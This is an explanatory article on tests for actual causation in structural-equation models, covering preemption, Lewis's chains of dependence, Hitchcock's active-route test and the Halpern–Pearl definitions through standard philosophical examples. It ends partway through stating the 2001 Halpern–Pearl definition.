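# Active causal paths: the test for actual causation in structural-equation models, and causal influence diagrams in AI safety

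## Preemption and structural-equation models

A structural-equation model consists of variables and equations that specify how each variable's value depends on the values of others. Biologists, economists and epidemiologists use such models to work out what would happen if someone changed one part of a system and left the rest alone. Around 2000, philosophers and computer scientists began using them to define what it means for one event to have caused another on a particular occasion. AI safety researchers have since marked some of the variables as an agent's decisions and utilities to study what an AI system has an incentive to do. A good case for learning how the equations work is *preemption*, which has long troubled philosophers of causation. In preemption, an event causes an outcome and thereby prevents a backup that would otherwise have caused it.

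A claim of *actual causation*, which many philosophers call token or singular causation, is about a particular case, such as "Suzy's throw broke the window." A general causal claim, such as "Smoking causes cancer," is about what one sort of thing does to another. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, notes that people usually make claims of actual causation after the fact. The truth of these claims depends on what happened, and they matter for blame and legal liability. The philosopher David Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, pointed out that a general claim of the form "C-events cause E-events" can mean that some C-event causes some E-event, that every E-event has a C-event among its causes, or that every C-event has an E-event among its effects. Lewis set general claims aside and analyzed causation only in particular cases.

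### The but-for test

The simplest test of actual causation is the *but-for test*. An event c was a but-for cause of an event e if both occurred and e would not have occurred without c. David Hume stated the idea in 1748, but he offered it as a rewording of a quite different definition, on which causes are events that regularly precede their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of "cause in fact" in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. To apply it, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment discrimination case, we "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." An outcome can have several but-for causes. For example, a collision may have depended both on one driver running a red light and on the other failing to signal a turn.

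The test fails in cases of preemption. The standard example is "Backup", from Hitchcock's *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001). Trainee, an assassin-in-training, is an excellent shot, so if he fires, Victim will die. If he does not fire, Supervisor will shoot Victim herself. Trainee fires, and Victim dies.

Trainee's shot clearly caused the death. But if he had not fired, Supervisor would have, and Victim would have died anyway, so the shot was not a but-for cause. Supervisor's readiness to fire was not one either, since Trainee would have fired without her. The test therefore gives the same result for both assassins, even though only Trainee shot Victim. Hitchcock traces published recognition of this problem back to at least 1925. Courts do not follow their own definition in such cases, and hold the preempting party liable but not the preempted one.

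Describing the outcome more finely would save the test here, but far too much would then count as a cause. Supervisor's bullet would have struck a moment later and from another angle, so *that* death, with its exact time and manner, did depend on Trainee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example of the problem. A poison works more slowly on a full stomach, so the time and manner of the victim's death depend on his having eaten dinner, and his dinner becomes one of the causes of his death. Lewis considered this fix in later work and rejected it, partly for that reason.

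### Lewis's chain of dependence

Lewis's 1973 repair kept the but-for test as a sufficient condition for causation. If e would not have occurred without c, then c is a cause of e. But c is also a cause of e if a *causal chain* links them, meaning a sequence of actual events that starts with c and ends with e, in which each event depends on the one before it. Such a chain makes c a cause of e even if e would have occurred without c.

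In "Backup", the missing link is Trainee's bullet in mid-flight. If Trainee had not fired, the bullet would not have been in the air. If the bullet had not been in the air, Victim would not have died, because Trainee would still have fired and Supervisor would therefore still have held back. The death thus depends on the bullet, which depends on Trainee's shot. No similar chain links Supervisor to the death.

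One objection to the second step is that if there had been no bullet in flight, Trainee would not have fired, so Supervisor would have fired and Victim would still have died. Lewis denied that Trainee would not have fired. The objection reasons from the absence of an effect back to the absence of its cause, which philosophers now call *backtracking*, and Lewis held that the conditionals relevant to causation do not work that way. On his theory, a statement about what would have happened is true if it holds in the possible situations most similar to the actual one. In the most similar situations without the bullet, history is unchanged until just before the bullet's flight, when a small violation of the laws of nature keeps the bullet from appearing. Trainee still fires, and Supervisor still does not.

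An account of causation in terms of dependence needs some rule like this, though it may look contrived. Lewis's example is a barometer, whose reading depends on the air pressure. If the reading had been higher, we could say either that the pressure would have been higher too or that the barometer would have been faulty. The first answer makes the pressure depend on the reading, so the reading would count as a cause of the pressure that caused it.

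Hitchcock objected in 2001 that the repair takes too much work. Everyone sees at once that Trainee's shot killed Victim. To reach that verdict by Lewis's method, one must find an event that the story never mentions and imagine a bullet vanishing while everything before that stays the same. It is hard to believe that the easy judgment rests on such reasoning. The repair also requires an intermediate event. If the weapons killed by unmediated action at a distance, there would be no bullet to remove, yet the verdict on Trainee would be the same.

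### The story in equations

Structural equations make the dependences in such a story explicit, and they are older than the philosophical debate. The geneticist Sewall Wright (1934), in *The Method of Path Coefficients*, dated his first use of the method to 1918 and said its purpose was to relate the correlations among variables to the functional relations among them. According to *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, two papers by the economist Trygve Haavelmo, published in 1943 and 1944, were the first rigorous treatment of causality. He defined causal quantities using hypothetical models in which some inputs vary while all others stay fixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits him as the first to see that economic models could guide policy, and says the modern framework grew out of that insight. Pearl's book *Causality*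 (2000) gave the framework its standard form, which philosophers then adopted.

Hitchcock models "Backup" with four variables, each of which takes the value 1 if an event occurs and 0 if it does not:

- T = 1. Trainee shoots.
- S = ¬T. Supervisor shoots exactly if Trainee does not.
- B = T. A bullet from Trainee is in flight exactly if he has shot.
- V = B ∨ S. Victim dies if that bullet is in flight, if Supervisor shoots, or both.

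Here ¬T means 1 − T, and B ∨ S means the larger of B and S. Solving the equations in order gives T = 1, S = 0, B = 1 and V = 1, which matches what happened.

T is an *exogenous* variable, meaning that factors outside the model determine its value, and its equation just gives that value. The other three are *endogenous*, meaning that other variables in the model determine their values. Each of their equations summarizes a set of conditionals, one for every combination of values on the right. V = B ∨ S summarizes four, including the conditional that if there were no bullet in flight and Supervisor did not shoot, Victim would live. The left side depends on the right, so the two sides can't be swapped as they can in algebra. B = T means that the bullet depends on the shot, and rewriting it as T = B would reverse that dependence.

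Pearl and Hitchcock disagree about what makes such an equation correct, though the calculations are the same on either view. Pearl takes the equations as basic descriptions of the mechanisms in a system. Hitchcock reads them as shorthand for conditionals of the kind Lewis used, so it may still be possible to explain causation in non-causal terms, as Lewis hoped.

A graph shows part of this at a glance. Modelers draw an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears on the right-hand side of the second's equation, and call the first a *parent* of the second. They omit from each equation any variable that could never make a difference. The graph of "Backup" is a diamond, with T → B → V on one side and T → S → V on the other. A *route* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, so two routes lead from T to V, one through the bullet and one through Supervisor.

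The arrow from S to V means that changing S would change V for some values of the other variables (here, if B were 0). An arrow does not show whether increasing one variable raises or lowers the other. The arrow from T to S, for example, would look the same if Supervisor copied Trainee instead of standing in for him. Nor does an arrow show what actually happened, since the arrow from S to V is there even though Supervisor never fired. A graph of a single episode therefore does not show what caused what in that episode. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) makes this point with a simpler story, in which Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy does not. Both have an arrow to the window's breaking, although only Suzy broke it. Identifying the actual cause requires the equations, the actual values, and some further criterion.

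Whether an arrow runs directly from one variable to another also depends on which variables the modeler includes. If the modeler leaves out the bullet, the last equation becomes V = T ∨ S, with an arrow straight from Trainee's shot to Victim's death.

All the models relevant here are *acyclic*, meaning that no variable depends on itself, either directly or through other variables. One can therefore order the equations so that each variable is determined before another equation uses it, and the exogenous values determine exactly one value for every other variable.

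### Interventions

To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, one replaces its equation with that value, leaves every other equation as it is, and solves again. This replacement is called an *intervention*, and in the graph it erases the arrows that lead into the variable. A randomized drug trial does something similar, since a coin flip determines who takes the drug, and the things that normally determine it, such as education or health insurance, no longer affect it.

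To evaluate the second step of Lewis's chain, the one that needed the vanishing bullet, we replace B = T with B = 0. The equations are now T = 1, S = ¬T, B = 0 and V = B ∨ S. T is still 1, so S is still 0. Since B and S are both 0, V is 0 and Victim lives.

| Intervention | T | S | B | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (what happened) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
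| S = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we had instead kept the equation B = T and treated it as ordinary algebra, B = 0 would imply T = 0, hence S = 1, and hence V = 1. This is the backtracking argument from the protest against Lewis. Replacing the equation blocks it, because nothing then connects the new value of B to T. A change made by intervention spreads along the arrows to downstream variables, never upstream. Lewis needed a theory of similarity between possible situations to get this result, but here it follows from how the calculation works.

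If X = x and Y = y in the model, then X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if setting X to at least one other value by intervention changes the value of Y. The second row of the table shows that Trainee's shot fails this but-for test, since V remains 1 when T is set to 0. Each step in Lewis's chain passes, because setting T to 0 makes B 0 and setting B to 0 makes V 0.

The equations also make a weakness in the chain account easier to see: its result can depend on which variables the model includes. If B is removed, so that V = T ∨ S, no chain of dependence connects T to V. V does not depend on T. The only other path from T to V runs through S, and although S depends on T, V does not depend on S, because Victim would still have died if Supervisor had fired as well. So on Lewis's definition, applied within a model, Trainee's shot is a cause of the death if the model includes the bullet and is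 not a cause otherwise. As Hitchcock observes, stories do not come with a model attached, and later definitions also depend on the choice of variables.

### Settings and probabilities

The equation T = 1 above both makes T part of the story and records the value T happened to have. Pearl separates these roles by making every variable in the story endogenous and using separate background variables for the outside factors that influence the story. An assignment of values to all the background variables is a *setting* (some authors call it a context). In an acyclic model, the setting determines the value of every variable, so a probability distribution over settings determines the probability of every event in the model. The distribution can represent uncertainty about a single case or how often each setting occurs in a population.

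A small extension of "Backup" shows how this works. Let N be 1 if Trainee keeps his nerve and G be 1 if Supervisor's gun works, and let T = N and S = ¬T ∧ G, where ∧ takes the smaller of two values. The equations for B and V stay the same. Suppose N is 1 with probability 0.9, G is 1 with probability 0.8, and the two are independent. Victim survives only if Trainee loses his nerve and Supervisor's gun is broken, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the probability of death is 0.98. If someone intervened to stop Trainee from shooting, Victim would die only if Supervisor's gun worked, so the probability of death would be 0.8. If someone intervened to make Trainee shoot, it would be 1. These figures support the general claim that in situations of this sort, a shot by the trainee raises the chance of death from 0.8 to 1.

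In both settings in which Trainee keeps his nerve, he fires, Supervisor does nothing, and Victim dies, so an onlooker could not tell the settings apart. The death depends on Trainee's shot only if Supervisor's gun is broken. Given that Trainee fired, the probability that his shot was a but-for cause is therefore 0.2, the probability that Supervisor's gun was broken. Yet hardly anyone would want to inspect that gun before saying who killed Victim. The active-route test, which Hitchcock proposed in 2001, makes the inspection unnecessary because it holds Supervisor's actual inaction fixed while changing what Trainee did.

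## The active-route test

Trainee's shot affects Victim in two ways that cancel out. It sends a bullet toward him, and it stops Supervisor from firing. The but-for test measures only the net effect, which is zero. Hitchcock proposed examining each route separately. To find the shot's effect through the bullet, we change whether Trainee shoots while holding Supervisor's behavior fixed.

### The definition

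A variable is *intermediate* between X and Z if it lies on some route from X to Z and is neither X nor Z itself. Hitchcock labels his condition "Act":

- A route from X to Z is *active* if and only if Z depends on X after we replace the equation of every intermediate variable outside that route with the variable's actual value.

"Depends" has its but-for meaning here. If every intermediate variable belongs to the route, we replace nothing and use the original equations. As a procedure, the test has five steps:

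1. Solve the equations to find the actual value of every variable.
2. Choose a route from X to Z.
3. Find the intermediate variables that are not on this route, and fix each at its actual value.
4. Set X to another value and solve for Z again.
5. If some value of X changes Z, the route is active.

Under the active-route test, if c and e are distinct events that both occurred, c is a cause of e exactly when an appropriate model has at least one active route from the variable for c to the variable for e. Hitchcock considers a model appropriate if it implies no false conditionals, does not represent two aspects of one event as cause and effect, and leaves out possibilities too remote to take seriously.

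Whether a route is active depends on the actual values of the variables. Suppose X influences Y, and Z = X ∧ Y. The graph has a direct arrow from X to Z, because changing X changes Z when Y is 1. This direct route is active if Y is actually 1, but inactive if Y is actually 0, because Z is then 0 whatever X is.

### Two suppositions at once

For Trainee's shot, the test relies on this conditional: if Trainee had not shot, and Supervisor had still not shot, Victim would not have died. The but-for test and Lewis's chains use simpler conditionals, which remove one event and let its effects follow. If we remove only Trainee's shot, Supervisor fires. The longer conditional rules this out in its if-clause. Hitchcock calls reasoning from a supposed change to its effects *foretracking*, so he calls conditionals of this kind *explicitly nonforetracking* (ENF) counterfactuals. We can evaluate this one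 in a structural-equation model by making two ordinary interventions at once, T = 0 and S = 0.

Lewis considered such conditionals meaningful. In *Causation As Influence*, he remarked that we can suppose P and Q together even if Q would have been false had P been true. But his definition of causation does not use them, because each link in one of his chains concerns the removal of a single event, such as the bullet in flight.

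If the model leaves out the bullet, the direct arrow from T to V means V can depend on T while S stays fixed. Removing one event at a time cannot reveal this dependence. Philosophers in Lewis's tradition often drew their examples as networks of neurons that stimulate or inhibit one another. Hitchcock reports that neither he nor anyone he asked had seen a drawing of this kind where one neuron affects another both directly and through a third.

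The equations alone determine which variables are intermediate, so we can hold Supervisor's inaction fixed without circularly assuming that Trainee's shot caused it. On Hitchcock's reading, the equations only summarize conditionals. So if Lewis was right that non-causal facts settle which conditionals are true, those facts also settle which routes are active.

Another worry is that fixing some variables and not others is arbitrary. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) starts from a later definition that also fixes variables at their actual values. It concedes that the idea looks "ad hoc" at first, but justifies it on the grounds that fixing the variables off a path lets us study causation along that path.

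### "Backup" without the bullet

If we leave out the bullet, three equations remain:

- T = 1
- S = ¬T
- V = T ∨ S

Their solution is T = 1, S = 0 and V = 1. One route runs directly from T to V, and the other runs through S.

| Route | Held fixed | Result of setting T = 0 | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T → V | S = 0 | V = 0 | yes |
| T → S → V | nothing | S = 1, V = 1 | no |

The direct route is active, so Trainee's shot caused the death. Adding the bullet back doesn't change this result, because with S fixed at 0, setting T to 0 makes B 0 and therefore V 0. Unlike Lewis's method, the active-route test gives the right answer whether or not we include the bullet.

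The state of Supervisor's gun no longer matters either. In the extended model, where S = ¬T ∧ G, Trainee's shot sets S to 0 whether or not the gun works. If we fix S at 0 and remove the shot, Victim lives, so the shot was a cause in both cases. A working gun was not a cause, because the only route from G to V runs through S, and since Trainee fired, Victim dies whatever the value of G.

Hitchcock argues that this also explains why the case seems so easy. The conditional mentions only Trainee, Supervisor and Victim, all of whom are in the story, and it is obviously true.

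### Suzy and Billy

"Backup" is a case of *early preemption*, in which something cuts off the backup process before the main process is complete. In *late preemption*, the backup process is still under way when the outcome occurs, and it fails only because the outcome has already happened. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's rock then flies through the place where the bottle stood. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle.

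Lewis's chains of dependence cannot handle this case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The flight of Suzy's rock depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on that flight, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if hers had vanished in midair. In "Backup", Supervisor had already held back by the time the bullet was in the air. Here the backup remains in play until the bottle breaks, so no event between Suzy's throw and the shattering can link them in a chain of dependence.

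The encyclopedia models the story with five equations:

- ST = 1. Suzy throws.
- BT = 1. Billy throws.
- SH = ST. Suzy's rock hits the bottle exactly if she throws.
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH. Billy's rock hits the bottle exactly if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit it.
- BS = SH ∨ BH. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it.

In the actual situation, Suzy hits the bottle (SH = 1), Billy does not (BH = 0), and the bottle shatters (BS = 1). Billy's throw has one route to the shattering, and Suzy's has two, because her hit both breaks the bottle and prevents Billy's hit.

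| Route | Held fixed | Change | Result | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST → SH → BS | BH = 0 | ST = 0 | SH = 0, BS = 0 | yes |
| ST → SH → BH → BS | nothing | ST = 0 | SH = 0, BH = 1, BS = 1 | no |
| BT → BH → BS | nothing | BT = 0 | BH = 0, BS = 1 | no |

If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived had Suzy not thrown, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw fails the test, because without it Suzy's rock would still have hit the bottle. The encyclopedia also fixes SH at 1 when it tests Billy's throw. The definition does not require this, since SH is not on any route from BT, but it does not change the result, because SH does not depend on Billy's throw.

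The result depends on including variables for the two hits. Without them, the equation for the shattering would be BS = ST ∨ BT, which treats the children alike and would equally describe a case in which both rocks hit at the same moment. Hitchcock proposed a weaker version of his test for that case. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, conclude that a model can distinguish a preempting cause from a preempted one only if some variable has a different value depending on which was the cause. They compare this to evidence in court, where a prosecutor might show which of two gunmen killed the victim by pointing to the side on which the bullet entered the body.

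One might object that the equation for BH builds in the answer. What really keeps Billy's rock from hitting the bottle is that the bottle has already shattered, whoever shattered it. Halpern and Pearl therefore also give a model in which the variables refer to times. In a simplified version, Suzy's rock is due at time 1 and Billy's at time 2:

- H₁ = ST. A rock hits the bottle at time 1.
- BS₁ = H₁. The bottle is in pieces at time 1.
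- H₂ = BT ∧ ¬BS₁. A rock hits the bottle at time 2, which requires an intact bottle.
- BS₂ = BS₁ ∨ H₂. The bottle is in pieces at time 2.

If we fix H₂ at its actual value, 0, and remove Suzy's throw, BS₁ and BS₂ are both 0. If we remove Billy's throw, BS₂ is still 1. So the test again identifies Suzy's throw as the cause, though no equation in this model makes one child's hit block the other's.

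Suzy's throw can be a cause even if it neither hastened the outcome nor changed its character. In Halpern and Pearl's example, Joe cannot drink his favorite cocktail from the bottle that night because it is broken. If Suzy had not thrown, his inability to drink from it would have occurred at the same time and in the same way, but her throw was still a cause of his disappointment.

Lewis eventually took a different approach to late preemption. On his revised theory, one event *influences* another if a range of changes to whether, when or how the first occurs would change whether, when or how the second occurs. One event causes another if a chain of influence runs from the first to the second. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or thrown a little sooner, the shattering would have been different, whereas the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

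The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Billy had thrown early enough, his rock would have arrived first and the shattering would have been different too. So Lewis has to say that this change to Billy's throw is too distant from what happened to count, although similar changes to Suzy's throw do count.

Suzy and Billy are still the usual test case for new methods. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an automatic search for causes and illustrates it with this example, where the search itself finds that Billy's miss should be held fixed.

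### "Dog Bite"

Hitchcock's main aim in 2001 was to show that causation is not *transitive*. A relation is transitive if, whenever a bears it to b and b bears it to c, a also bears it to c. Lewis's chains make causation transitive by definition. Transitivity seems right for most chains of causes, in which the last event depends on the first as well as on the one just before it, but some chains look like counterexamples.

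In the philosopher Michael McDermott's "Dog Bite" example, a right-handed terrorist has to press a button at noon to set off a bomb. Shortly before noon, a dog bites his right hand. He presses the button with his left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and his pressing the button with his left hand caused the explosion. Yet the bite does not seem to have caused the explosion.

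D is 1 if the dog bites. P is 0 if the terrorist does not press the button, 1 if he presses it with his right hand, and 2 if he presses it with his left. E is 1 if the bomb explodes.

- D = 1
- P = 1 + D
- E = P ∧ 1, the smaller of P and 1

Removing the bite changes P from 2 to 1, and setting P to 0 changes E from 1 to 0. But removing the bite does not change E, since pressing with the right hand also causes the explosion. The only route is D → P → E, so there are no variables off the route to hold fixed. E does not depend on D, so the route is inactive. In "Backup", dependence failed because two routes canceled out. Here it fails because the bite affects which hand he uses, while the explosion depends only on whether he presses the button.

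The philosopher L. A. Paul argued that this is not a failure of transitivity, because the two causal claims involve different aspects of the pressing and so do not form a chain. On her view, the bite caused the pressing to be left-handed, but the explosion resulted from its being a pressing. Hitchcock allows that we could describe the case this way, but sees no reason to insist on it unless we already need causation to be transitive.

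The bite would be a cause in a different model with separate variables for the two hands, where L = D for the left, R = ¬D for the right, and E = L ∨ R. If we fix R at its actual value, 0, and remove the bite, L is 0 and the bomb does not explode, so the route through L is active.

Hitchcock rejects this model because it relies on the doubtful claim that if the dog had not bitten the terrorist, and he had still not used his right hand, he would not have used his left hand either. He wanted the bomb to explode, so he would probably have used his left. The bite made him use his left hand only by keeping him from using his right, but the model wrongly treats these as two separate effects of the bite.

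He does accept a different verdict in a related case. If we take seriously the possibility of the dog mauling the terrorist so badly that he could not press the button, D needs a third value, and the explosion depends on D. It is then reasonable to say that the mere bite, as opposed to a mauling, was a cause of the explosion.

### "Boulder" and the direct arrow

The other counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder breaks loose and rolls toward a hiker, who sees it coming, ducks, and survives. Let F be 1 if the boulder falls, K be 1 if the hiker ducks, and S now be 1 if the hiker survives.

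- F = 1
- K = F
- S = ¬F ∨ K

The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen. Once it was falling, he would have died if he had not ducked. So on Lewis's definition, the boulder's fall was a cause of the hiker's survival. That is hard to accept, because without the fall he would not have been in danger.

| Route | Held fixed | Result of setting F = 0 | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F → S | K = 1 | S = 1 | no |
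| F → K → S | nothing | K = 0, S = 1 | no |

Neither route is active, so the boulder's fall was not a cause of the hiker's survival. The graph has the same triangular shape as the graph of "Backup" without the bullet, but the equations differ. In "Backup", Victim's life depends on what Trainee does once we fix Supervisor's inaction, whereas the hiker is safe whether or not the boulder falls once we fix his ducking.

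The second row of the table depends on what Hitchcock admits is a loophole. The fall endangered the hiker, but it also protected him by making him duck. To isolate the protective effect, we would have to remove the fall while holding the danger fixed. But the danger corresponds to a direct arrow from F to S, which has no intermediate variable to fix. Hitchcock does not consider this a weakness, because he thinks we cannot separate the benefit of being made to duck from the risk that made ducking necessary.

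We can get around the loophole by adding a variable. Let M be 1 if the boulder reaches a point one meter from the hiker's head, when it is too late to duck, and let K be 1 only if he ducks in time. This ensures that M and K do not affect each other. The equations become:

- F = 1
- K = F
- M = F
- S = ¬M ∨ K

Now the danger passes through M. If we fix M at its actual value, 1, and set F to 0, then K is 0 and S is 0. The route F → K → S is therefore active, and the boulder's fall is a cause of the hiker's survival. Adding M to "Boulder" reverses the verdict, although adding the bullet to "Backup" did not change the verdict there.

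The first of Hitchcock's two replies is that his theory explains why nobody thinks the fall saved the hiker, even if it did. To evaluate the conditional that supports saying the fall saved him, we have to imagine that the boulder never fell and yet was one meter from his head, as if someone had teleported it there. People do not normally reason this way.

Hitchcock's preferred reply is that M does not belong in the model. When we include F and K, we take seriously the possibility that the boulder falls and the hiker does not duck, which is easy to do because he might have been looking the other way or been too tired to react. If we included M, we would also have to take seriously a boulder that hurtles toward him without having fallen, which is too far-fetched. If we had a reason to consider this possibility, such as a camouflaged boulder launcher on the hillside, Hitchcock would accept that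 the fall saved the hiker's life by making him duck in time.

Andreas and Günther ask in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* why the same complaint does not apply to Suzy and Billy. In that case, the test has us imagine that Suzy did not throw, Billy did, and his rock still did not hit the bottle. This combination violates the equations just as the floating boulder does. They conclude that holding actual facts fixed fails in "Boulder" for the same reason it works in cases of preemption.

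One answer, suggested by Hitchcock's reasoning, is that people often miss what they throw at, but boulders do not appear from nowhere. This is less convincing in Halpern and Pearl's version of the story, where Billy's aim is perfect. We still judge that Suzy broke the bottle, and it is not obvious that we do so by imagining that Billy misses.

Another of Hall's stories, which Halpern and Pearl also discuss, makes the reply look even weaker. Billy has an illness that is not fatal. A doctor gives him medicine on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor, who would otherwise have treated him, does not. One dose is harmless, but two are lethal. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to hold back, and this kept Billy alive, but Monday's treatment does not seem to be a cause of his being alive on Wednesday. If F stands for Monday's dose, K for Tuesday's doctor giving no dose and S for Billy's survival, the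 equations are the same as in "Boulder", and no route is active.

Suppose we add a variable for whether the drug is in Billy's body on Tuesday. If we hold it fixed at its actual value and remove Monday's treatment, Tuesday's doctor gives Billy a second dose and he dies, so the route through the doctor's restraint becomes active. This time the possibility we have to imagine is ordinary, since a nurse might have given Billy a dose on Monday and failed to record it. We therefore cannot exclude the extra variable as far-fetched. Defenders of the test must either find another reason to exclude it or accept that Monday's treatment helped keep Billy alive.

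### Lewis's defense of transitivity

Lewis would accept that conclusion without any extra variable. He discusses eight alleged counterexamples to transitivity, including the dog bite and the double dose, and finds the same pattern in all of them. Black makes a move that would normally help him win, but Red makes an effective countermove and wins. Black's move caused the countermove, which caused Red's victory, so Lewis concludes that Black's move was a cause of that victory. The move determined which of two ways Black would lose, and in either case something caused him to lose.

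He attributes the contrary intuition to three mistakes:

- Black's move often prevents a quicker or more direct victory for Red, and people wrongly infer that it cannot also have caused the victory that took place.
- People confuse what moves of this kind usually lead to with what this one led to.
- People notice that Red would have won anyway. But anyone who accepts that Trainee killed Victim has already agreed that an effect need not depend on its cause.

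Lewis also appeals to the practice of historians, who trace chains of causes and conclude that the first event caused the last. Over long periods, they can rarely know whether the last event would have happened without the first.

The active-route test answers the third point. In "Backup", the death depends on Trainee's shot once we hold Supervisor's inaction fixed. In Hitchcock's model of "Dog Bite", we cannot make the explosion depend on the bite by holding anything fixed. So we can accept preemption without accepting that the dog caused the explosion. Hitchcock also denies that the counterexamples share one structure. They look alike only if we remove events one at a time. ENF counterfactuals show that "Dog Bite" has a single route whose steps do not combine, while "Boulder" has two routes that cancel.

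Halpern and Pearl object to inferring "Black's action caused Red to win" from "Black's action caused Red to win in one way rather than another." Suppose heavy rain in April prevents a forest fire in May, and the forest burns in June instead. The rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but they deny that it caused the fire. This example will not persuade Lewis, who discusses it and accepts that the rain was a cause of the fire. The argument from history is also inconclusive, because if the last event in most causal chains depends on the first, as Hitchcock thinks, historians who reason along such chains will usually be right even if causation is not transitive.

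Intuitions about such cases may not settle the dispute. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, notes that philosophers still disagree about the verdicts in many standard examples, and he doubts that a theory of causation should rest on them. Hitchcock's central argument relies less on these intuitions. Lewis needed transitivity to connect Trainee's shot to Victim's death through the bullet. The active-route test connects the shot to the death directly, so preemption no longer gives a reason to insist that causation is transitive.

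## Overdetermination and the Halpern–Pearl definitions

In cases of preemption, the active-route test works by holding something fixed, such as Supervisor's inaction or Billy's miss. In *symmetric overdetermination*, two events are each enough to produce an outcome and neither cuts the other off, so there is nothing of this kind to hold fixed. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a window at the same moment, and either would have broken it alone. Let A be 1 if Suzy throws, B be 1 if Billy throws, and W be 1 if the window breaks:

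- A = 1
- B = 1
- W = A ∨ B

The only route from A to W is the direct arrow. No arrow leads from A to B, so B is not an intermediate variable and we hold nothing fixed. Setting A to 0 leaves W at 1, so the route is inactive. Fixing B at its actual value would not change this, since Billy's rock is enough to break the window. Adding separate variables for the two hits would not change it either, since Billy's rock hits the window regardless of what Suzy does. The same reasoning applies to Billy, so neither throw counts as a cause.

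Hitchcock noted in 2001 that Lewis's theory has the same shortcoming. Lewis had set such cases aside because he had no clear intuitions about them. In his later survey, Hitchcock reports that most people consider each throw a cause, though he allows that the throws might instead be parts of one joint cause. Later definitions differ on whether each throw is a cause or only part of one.

### Weakly active routes

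Hitchcock's own remedy is to let variables off the route take values they did not actually have, provided that this does not change the values along the route. Values for a set of variables off a route from X to Z, intermediate or not, are in the route's *redundancy range* if setting the variables to those values would leave every variable on the route after X, including Z, at its actual value. The route is *weakly active* if Z depends on X when some set of off-route variables is held fixed at values in this range.

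For Suzy's throw, the calculation has three steps:

1. The route is A → W, and the only variable off it is B.
2. Set B to 0. Since A is 1, W is still 1, so this value is in the redundancy range.
3. Keep B at 0 and set A to 0. W is now 0, so the route is weakly active.

Billy's throw passes in the same way. Every active route is also weakly active, because actual values are always in the redundancy range. The verdicts on "Dog Bite" and "Boulder" do not change. In "Boulder", for example, supposing that the hiker did not duck would make the direct route matter, but this value is outside the range because he would then have died. Still, Hitchcock conceded that the weaker condition was less intuitive and less well motivated than the original, and he used the original for his main examples.

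The redundancy range turns out to be too narrow for some cases of overdetermination. In an example from *Causes and Explanations*, two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote to pass, and a machine counts the votes:

- V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1
- M = V₁ + V₂
- P = 1 if M is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

The first vote can make a difference only if the second voter votes against. But that would change M, which is on the route V₁ → M → P, from 2 to 1, so the route is not weakly active. It would have been if we had left out the machine. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses this example against a very similar definition by Ned Hall. He concludes that changes off the route should be allowed to alter variables along it, as long as they do not alter the outcome.

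### The causal beam

Pearl published his first definition in the last chapter of *Causality* (2000). The chapter discusses the *NESS test* from legal theory, on which a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Suzy's throw passes this test because it is sufficient by itself. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls it striking that Pearl then turned to more complicated technical notions and never returned to the NESS test.

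The main such notion is *sustenance*, which roughly means that an event keeps an outcome in place whatever values certain other variables take. For each variable in the model, Pearl selects parents whose actual values guarantee the variable's actual value, regardless of its other parents. He then replaces the other parents with constants in that variable's equation. He calls the simplified model a *causal beam* and applies the but-for test inside it. An event is an *actual cause* if it passes when the constants are the replaced parents' actual values, and a *contributory cause* if it passes only with other constants.

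Suzy's throw guarantees that the window breaks, so we can keep A in the equation for W and replace B with a constant. W depends on A if the constant is 0, but not if it is 1, the actual value of B. Each throw is therefore a contributory cause but not an actual cause.

This definition also fails on the voting machine example. M is 2 only because both people voted in favor, so we cannot replace either vote with a constant. Changing one vote then leaves M at 1, and the measure still passes. Under this definition, the measure's passing therefore has no cause of either kind. *Causes and Explanations* traces such problems to the way the beam is built. What we set aside depends only on how each variable relates to its parents, not on the cause and effect in question.

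Sustenance also makes verdicts depend on options that nobody took. In another example from *Causes and Explanations*, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match would burn it down. The verdict changes if each could instead have called the fire department, which would have saved the forest whatever the other did. One match then no longer guarantees the fire regardless of what the other arsonist does, so neither match sustains the fire by itself, even though neither arsonist called. Halpern and Pearl found it strange that the unused option should matter.

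### The 2001 definition

Halpern and Pearl first published a replacement in the 2001 conference version of *Causes and Explanations*. It chooses what to set aside separately for each pair of cause and effect. In a given model and setting, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and Y = y both actually hold.
2. We can divide the endogenous variables into *process variables*, which include X, and *off-path variables*, and find an alternative value x′ for X and values for the off-path variables, such that:
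   - (a) if we set X to x′ and the off-path variables to the chosen values, Y is no longer y;
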